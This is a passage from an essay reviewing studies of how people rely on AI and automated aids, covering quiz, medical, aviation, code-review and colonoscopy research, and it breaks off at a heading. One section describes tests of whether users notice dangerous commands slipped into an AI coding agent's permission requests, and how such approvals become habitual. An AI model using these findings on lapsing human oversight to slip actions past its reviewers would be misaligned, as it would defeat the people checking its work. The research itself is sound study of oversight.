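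In Study 1, participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of the questions for which it was set to be wrong. They followed its wrong answer on about 80 per cent of the questions on which they opened it, or about 42 per cent of all the questions for which it was wrong. Some would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. Accuracy fell by about 14 points when the chatbot was wrong. If all of that harm came from questions on which participants opened it, it lost them a correct answer on about 27 per cent of those questions, which is serious but much less than 80 per cent.

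Participants with the chatbot also did better on average than those without it. If the chatbot was wrong half the time, the figures from Study 1 imply that those with it averaged about 51 per cent correct, compared with 46 per cent for those without. So although people were bad at spotting the chatbot's errors, the experiment doesn't show that they would have been better off without it.

They were also too confident. In Study 1, people with the chatbot averaged 77 per cent confidence, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In Study 3, which measured confidence after each question, confidence was higher when the chatbot was available and about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Participants were still more likely to be right on questions where they felt more confident.

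*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to decline to answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

Study 2 gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, this time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Time pressure did not clearly make people follow the chatbot more often. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time under pressure and 74.6 per cent without. But in the pooled analysis, they corrected its errors in only 6.2 per cent of such cases under pressure, a fall of about 12 points. Shaw and Nave estimate that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it, but the confidence interval runs from almost no change to a tenfold increase. When the chatbot was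 right, people who used it lost much less accuracy to the time limit.

In Study 3, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they read from the chatbot, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they got only 45.5 per cent of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on questions without it. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, it is unclear which of the two helped.

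Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback alone. Their participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the early conversations. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right later persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the AI that had been right and 48 per cent for the one that had been wrong, which was not a reliable difference.

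### Rejecting good advice

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found the opposite problem among medical professionals. The paper combines results from six simulated diagnostic tasks, in which more than 300 participants read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and several kinds of endoscopy. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was about 80 per cent accurate in the tasks for which the paper gives a figure.

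When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their diagnosis only about 28 per cent of the time. They seldom abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but they often kept a wrong diagnosis after the AI gave the right one. This pattern was strongest for knee MRIs and reversed for spinal X-rays, where only seven specialists took part and each read 12 images.

The advice still improved accuracy on average, but the paper reports the gain as 2 percentage points in its abstract and 3.5 in its results. It also gives two different estimates of the average size of each bias, although the direction of each bias is the same in both.

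The paper's score for "appropriate reliance" was 28 per cent. When the participant and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as appropriate only if the participant became more confident. A doctor who was already certain of an easy diagnosis and stayed certain would have lowered the score. The score therefore doesn't show that participants relied on the AI wrongly in the other 72 per cent of cases.

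Doctors don't always err in this direction. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help from a language model, even though they often misjudged when to rely on it. They adopted the model's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore failed to adopt correct answers and gave up their own correct answers at about the same rate.

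### Trusting a system without letting go

People can trust a system without wanting to hand everything over to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computer science students, answered questions about short videos and inspected what they believed were an AI's answers. After each one, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task in future, use it but check its output, or delegate fully.

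In 217 of the 392 trials, participants rated their trust at 3 or 4. They kept control in 79.3 per cent of those trials, mostly by checking the output, although in 26 trials they rejected the AI's help altogether. They were much more likely to delegate fully at the higher rating, doing so in about 12 per cent of trials with a rating of 3 and about 42 per cent of trials with a rating of 4.

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults and found a similar preference. Many were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

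But both studies asked people what they would do, and people may say they would check without doing so. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science task. The professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Despite its title, the study by Chiatti and colleagues did not record delegation as it happened. They propose doing so in future by logging what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control.

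### Why people err in both directions

One likely reason is that participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question, whereas the medical professionals had already committed to a diagnosis. Changing it meant admitting a mistake, at least to themselves. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because Jones and colleagues also had participants answer first, and without feedback an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them nearly half the time.

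Those participants had little reason to trust their own answers. When the researchers tried out the questions on another group, people got 47 per cent right with two options to choose from, about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who can't check an argument can easily be talked out of a correct answer. A specialist has more reason to stick with a diagnosis, and will more often be right to do so, but can also use that knowledge to defend a mistake.

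People also treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with the help of two AIs. Overall, teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from the AIs, and the AIs misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10 per cent of the time. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the sources make different mistakes, but it can lead people to reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

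People who can't reliably tell good advice from bad will sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. If they become more trusting, they will reject good advice less often but accept bad advice more often, and becoming more sceptical has the opposite effect. Which error is more common depends mostly on how much they trust the system and how strongly they hold their first opinion.

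### Explanations, confidence scores and forced thinking

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is, for example by showing an explanation or a level of certainty.

Explanations do not always help people decide when to rely on a system. In the experiment by He and colleagues, explaining the AI's logic did not improve participants' self-assessment or their reliance on the AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's recommendations without making the final decisions more accurate. An explanation helps if it is easier to check than the answer. Otherwise it may only make the answer more persuasive, even if the answer is wrong, because a system can generate a fluent explanation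 for a wrong answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports a similar problem with citations. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34 per cent if it didn't. When they were right and the model was wrong, they switched to its answer 65 per cent of the time with a citation and 8 per cent without. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers was therefore 12 points with citations and 26 without. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

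Confidence scores can help people decide when to rely on a system if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people AI advice on logic puzzles. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20 per cent, while badly calibrated ones improved it by only 2 per cent. Participants tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and badly calibrated low scores led them to reject advice that was right. Good scores help people distinguish the cases where they should rely on the system from those where they shouldn't, which they find hard to do, but only if the maker can calibrate the system for the cases on which people will use it.

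Other designs make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of these designs, called cognitive forcing functions. One required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, and another made them wait for its advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. They also mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

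Requiring people to answer before they see a system's advice might also make them less willing to change their minds. The medical professionals studied by Cabitza and colleagues all answered first, and rejecting good advice was a larger problem for them than accepting bad advice. The study had no comparison group who saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first was the cause. Still, it suggests that hospitals should measure both kinds of error before adopting such a rule. If doctors already ignore most good advice, a measure against overreliance could do more harm than good.

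Of the remedies here, feedback has the best evidence. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people who received feedback along with payment rejected more bad advice and accepted more good advice. But feedback is hard to provide outside an experiment, because a radiologist, unlike someone taking a quiz, seldom finds out immediately whether a draft was right.

### Are the experiments realistic?

Many of these experiments use puzzles with little at stake, and the researchers choose the AI's mistakes. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, and its wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting. A person using a good AI at work will see a much lower error rate and can often consult a colleague or another source. These differences could make people seem worse at deciding when to rely on AI than they are in real life. But participants also know that someone is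 watching them, answer only a few questions and may expect a trick, so they could be more careful than usual.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a choice between accepting and rejecting an AI's output is realistic for some software, such as programs that suggest the next lines of code or text. They acknowledge that this choice doesn't capture longer collaborations, in which people make many small decisions and revise the result as they go.

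The study by Ma and colleagues is closer to such work. In it, 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to complete a task that a large software company had used in hiring. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not show who had left. If someone simply gave the task to the agent, it invented a measure of leaving from the data and then predicted that measure from the same data, so the model looked extremely accurate but was meaningless.

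Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 made this mistake. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but were also more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, so they finished less. People who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, the researchers treat these results as hypotheses to test. The time limit may also have made delegation more tempting, since the job applicants originally given the task had several days and no AI.

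Even this study relied on a trap that the researchers understood in advance. Researchers can measure overreliance and underreliance precisely in a puzzle because they know the answer. In most professional work nobody has an answer key, which is one of the main ways it differs from a puzzle, so it's hard to say whether someone was right to accept an AI's output.

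## Do people check less as they get used to a system?

When a radiologist reads a scan in full before opening an accurate program's draft, she usually finds that the draft was right, so the reading took time and changed nothing. When she skips a reading, usually nothing bad happens, or at least nothing she hears about. Other patients are also waiting for her attention. After approving several hundred drafts in a row, she may sign the next one without really asking whether it is correct.

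Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how a decline in checking can reinforce itself. People who have good experiences with a system trust it more and check it less. Because the system rarely fails, checking less seldom causes them problems, so they check even less. A failure lowers their trust and leads them to check more, and in the experiments failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. But people only react to failures they notice, and someone who has stopped checking will miss many of them.

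### The early experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, and watched for malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

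After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when steering and managing fuel competed for their attention. Some participants had a routine that was consistently poor, so unchanging performance may be enough to make people stop watching a system closely, even if it doesn't work well.

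*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

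Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
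| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid, which gained them about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless argued that the findings should cause alarm about modern cockpits. On the students' figures, the aid would do more harm than good only if an error on one of the twelve bad events were nearly twice as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. That could well be true in a real aircraft, if the faults that an automatic monitor misses are also the unusual and dangerous ones.

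The students estimated on average that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. If they really believed that it missed almost a fifth of events, they had good reason to keep watching the gauges. They also gained little from the attention they saved, since they kept the aircraft on target no better than the students without the aid. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

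The experiment compared people with and without an aid, so it shows that an aid reduces checking but not how the reduction develops over time.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues tracked people's checking over time. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, and most of them had an aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, a student had to click on particular readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of everything each student looked at.

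As the students got used to the aid, they opened fewer readings. They mostly dropped readings that were useful but not essential, and still opened more than 90 per cent of those they needed to verify the diagnosis. Most of the decline was therefore a gain in efficiency, which a count of clicks alone would not show. The exception was the most complex faults, which students could verify only by intervening in the system and watching the result. They verified these less completely than simpler faults, especially if their aid also carried out the repair once they approved its diagnosis. Students with that aid mostly left out the interventions.

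When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the roughly 40 students who had an aid followed it. Seven of them had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no more time than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which students still went through the steps of checking but no longer paid attention to what they saw.

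This makes checking hard to measure. A hospital's records might show that a radiologist scrolled through every image of every scan, even if she took in very little. It would be more informative to know how long she paused when an image contradicted the draft, but the hospital could only use that if it knew which drafts were wrong.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a program that writes and edits software and can run commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program work without ever asking permission (full auto-approval) in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was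 over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the program more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people in about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when the program starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the program, but do so by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving each action beforehand.

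This is plausible, because someone who has to approve every action has less need to interrupt. But interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Anthropic used its own AI to sort them by reason, and in 32 per cent the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent the program was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Uninterrupted turns are even harder to interpret, because the record is the same whether the user watched and was satisfied or wasn't watching at all.

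Some of the difference may also exist because the heaviest users are different people, not because people change with experience. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the program run by itself. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they didn't like.

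Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives data on the prompts that users still saw. Users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the program presented for the work ahead.

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because a careful user would approve that many if they ought to refuse only three requests in a hundred. The figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything, but they have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. Someone may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, whereas most commands are routine steps towards a goal they have already chosen.

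To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when they appeared after 50 or more other requests.

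The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits with approval becoming a habit. But about 83 per cent of testers missed the command even early in a session, so most of the failure had little to do with how long they had been clicking in that session. They may have brought the habit from other work, or may never have read such requests carefully. Differences between testers could also explain part of the fall. Someone who approves every request immediately gets through more of them, so careless testers may have made up more of the group that reached 50 requests. Anthropic could rule this out by randomly choosing the dangerous command's position in advance and counting every tester, including those who stopped before reaching it, but it does not report doing so.

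The setting was also artificial. The testers were paid for their time and were not working on their own projects, which could have made them less careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in a post announcing that an automated check would replace permission requests as the default, and a low catch rate for people helps to justify that change. It reported that the check had blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous commands at a high rate, but the rate among ordinary users could be quite different.

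### Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers who review finished code have more time to think than someone answering a prompt. On most shared software projects, another programmer reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests, and compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

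| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and line comments fell by 22 per cent. In the second half of their reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers approved more often than in the first half, 28 per cent approved less often, and 20 per cent did not change. Even at the end, fewer than half of all reviews were approvals.

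The researchers also looked at human-written code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8 per cent of human-written pull requests and 30.7 per cent of those from AI agents. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about 10 points below the rate for AI agents. So reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. But the comparison is by calendar month and does not follow individual reviewers as they gain experience. The kinds of work that people and agents did may also have changed. If programmers began to give their easier tasks to agents, human-written code would on average become harder to approve and AI-written code easier, even if reviewers read it as carefully as before.

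Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains the results better than justified trust does, mainly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that the agents were good, the reviewers would have approved more code while inspecting it just as closely.

That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection, but they are only a partial one, because reviewers mostly comment on things that need changing. If the code gets better, a reviewer who reads every line will approve more of it and comment less.

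*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, gives some further reason to doubt that reviewers simply grew more careless. It examined 10,104 line comments and found no steady decline in how specific they were, how varied their vocabulary was, or how often they asked a question or called for a change. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. So although reviewers commented less often, their comments were about as good as before. Reviewers would produce this pattern if they stayed careful but found fewer faults, or if they approved some changes with little or no checking and read the rest properly.

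### Habit or justified trust?

The earlier calculations of the value of a check showed that people can have good reasons to check less. A fall in the number of errors they catch doesn't show whether they had such reasons. Someone who rightly checks only one output in ten will miss most of the remaining errors, as a careless person would. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often the system was wrong and whether people adjusted their checking as that rate changed.

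The code-review studies lack that information. AI agents received updates during 2025, and Yu, Jia and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Instead, they estimated whether each reviewer's approval was associated with the number of reviews the person had done or with the calendar date. It was associated with the number of reviews, and the date added little. This counts against the idea that all the agents got better over the same months. However, a person's review count and the date always rise together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two reliably. Reviewers who also write the agent's instructions might also get better code with experience because they learn to write better instructions.

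Researchers could help settle this by measuring how often approved changes later had to be repaired or reversed. That rate should not have risen if the extra approvals were justified, but it should have risen if reviewers had stopped reading, unless the code had improved enough to compensate. Many public projects keep a history that researchers could use to count repairs, although a repair may come months later and some faults are never found.

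Workload could produce the same rise in approvals without a habit or change in trust. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest that requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. They can't confirm this from their data, because the figure combines waiting and reading, and they found no clear link between how long a review took to arrive and whether it approved the change. A record of how long reviewers had each file open would be better, though Manzey's experiment with students shows that even an open file may go unread. If workload is the cause, checking should recover when the queue gets shorter, whereas a habit would probably last longer.

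If experienced users move from approving actions to watching them, as Anthropic suggests, their interruptions should fall mostly on turns that are going wrong. They should also stop about as many harmful actions as newer users do, counting both the ones they refuse beforehand and the ones they halt midway. Neither of Anthropic's data sets shows this. The planted-command test measured only refusals beforehand, so it did not count testers who would have noticed the damage seconds later. That would often be soon enough for a bad edit, which programmers can undo, but too late for a command that sends private data to a stranger.

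The experiments suggest that habit and justified trust both affect how much people check. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people kept watching a routine whose reliability kept changing, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a strong effect, so people's checking does respond to evidence about the system. But Skitka's students followed an aid's wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them and thought the aid less reliable than it was, which is hard to explain as justified trust. Researchers could study both influences together by planting errors at random moments in people's real work, after periods when the system had done well or badly. After a bad period, people should catch more planted errors than before if their checking depends mainly on justified trust, and about as few as before if it is mainly habit.

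## Does judgement weaken when a system does the deciding?

People who stop checking a system's work also stop practising the judgement they would need to check it or to do without it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the consequences in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail. A failure usually means something is wrong with the plant, so the operator then needs more skill than usual. But automation has taken over the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

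Manual skills fade differently from mental ones. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. People lose this timing when they don't use it, so an operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. Clumsy control also makes a fault harder to find, because the operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the plant or from their own last adjustment.

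Mental skills depend on knowledge that people can recall efficiently only if they use it often. Operators also learn how an industrial plant works by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. In 1983, some of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on these people's skills, which later operators would have no chance to learn.

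An operator whose skills are intact can also decide badly if they don't know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time.

Apart from lacking information, people may do badly without a system for three reasons. They may have lost a skill they used to have (*deskilling*). They may never have formed the skill, because they delegated the task from the start. Or they may still have it but make less effort, perhaps because they have got used to help. Effort can recover quickly, but a faded skill needs practice, and a skill that never formed needs teaching. A single test without the system can't distinguish these reasons, because the score is low in every case. Researchers also need to know how the same people did before they started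 using the system, or some time after they stopped.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They started from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

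Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied which automated systems they could use. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots without the autopilot or its steering guidance left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7. With the automation on, the figures were 0 and 4. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without the automation. The pilots had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when those in one of the hand-flying conditions missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

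The pilots did worse at navigation. A 747's flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but they made mistakes because they didn't consult the chart to work out what had to happen next. Four didn't set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

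The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, which still worked. The other five all left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them four or more times.

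An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. This is plausible, but the correlation comes from only 16 people, and a pilot who finds it hard to concentrate might daydream more and navigate worse regardless of how automation had affected their skill.

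The study also didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation and no longer practised it, so it is reasonable to infer that their skills had faded, but some may never have been good at it. The test was also harder than an ordinary flight, since most of the pilots didn't know the airport and the copilot was told not to offer advice. The best reason to believe that the pilots' skills had faded is that the results resemble those of the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after a break.

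### The colonoscopy dispute

Studies of colonoscopy do have earlier measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI programs now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

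Three studies measured how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have started using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection at four Polish centres before and after AI arrived. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

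| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | One centre, no beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 2,356 with AI, 2,356 without | 5,013 over three phases |
| When the doctors worked without AI | About three months before it arrived, and three months after, on days when it was off | Over three years, in rooms that didn't have it | Before they had AI, and after its removal |
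| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | An adenoma | A polyp (any growth) of at least 5 mm |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 28.3% before and 27.2% after (experienced); 31.9% and 36.3% (less experienced) |

The Polish drop of 6 points is unlikely to be chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres with more room for patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways the study did not record, and the doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence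 in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, although that time could greatly affect how many adenomas they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain some of the drop without any change in the doctors. Or the doctors may have become less careful, and the AI made up for about half of the loss. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

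The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

If AI did cause the drop, lost skill is not the most likely reason. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and had used AI for about three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out other trends over the period, but it applies equally to deskilling by AI. Their explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it, which is a drop in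 effort rather than skill.

The Japanese study lasted long enough for skills to fade. Half of the centre's rooms had AI, so doctors worked both with and without it. Over three years their detection rate without AI didn't fall, and it improved among doctors who had started at 25 per cent or higher. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement for other reasons could have hidden a loss of skill from using it. An editorial published with the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI.

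Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry, that AI might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. The Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the Japanese team answered that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor saw them. They thought it more likely that the two patient groups differed in some way the study had not measured.

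If so, comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than they seemed. The claim about deskilling is less affected, because it depends on the trend among colonoscopies done without AI. The reply repeats that the study found no evidence of deskilling, but acknowledges that the existing studies differ too much to allow a definite conclusion.

The Norwegian study comes closest to separating lost skill from reduced effort, because it tested doctors after the AI had been removed. It found no significant change in either group. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the drop among the Polish doctors may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using AI on other days, and might have recovered once they stopped.

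The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some loss, however. Its confidence intervals include a fall of about five points in either group, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the roughly 17 months, on average, between their first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. The AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors, who may have relied on it too little to get worse. Together, the three studies give some evidence of a temporary drop in effort, but very little of a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. A trial could test this by having doctors alternate between long periods with and without AI, and measuring how quickly their detection recovers after each switch.

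### Skills that never form

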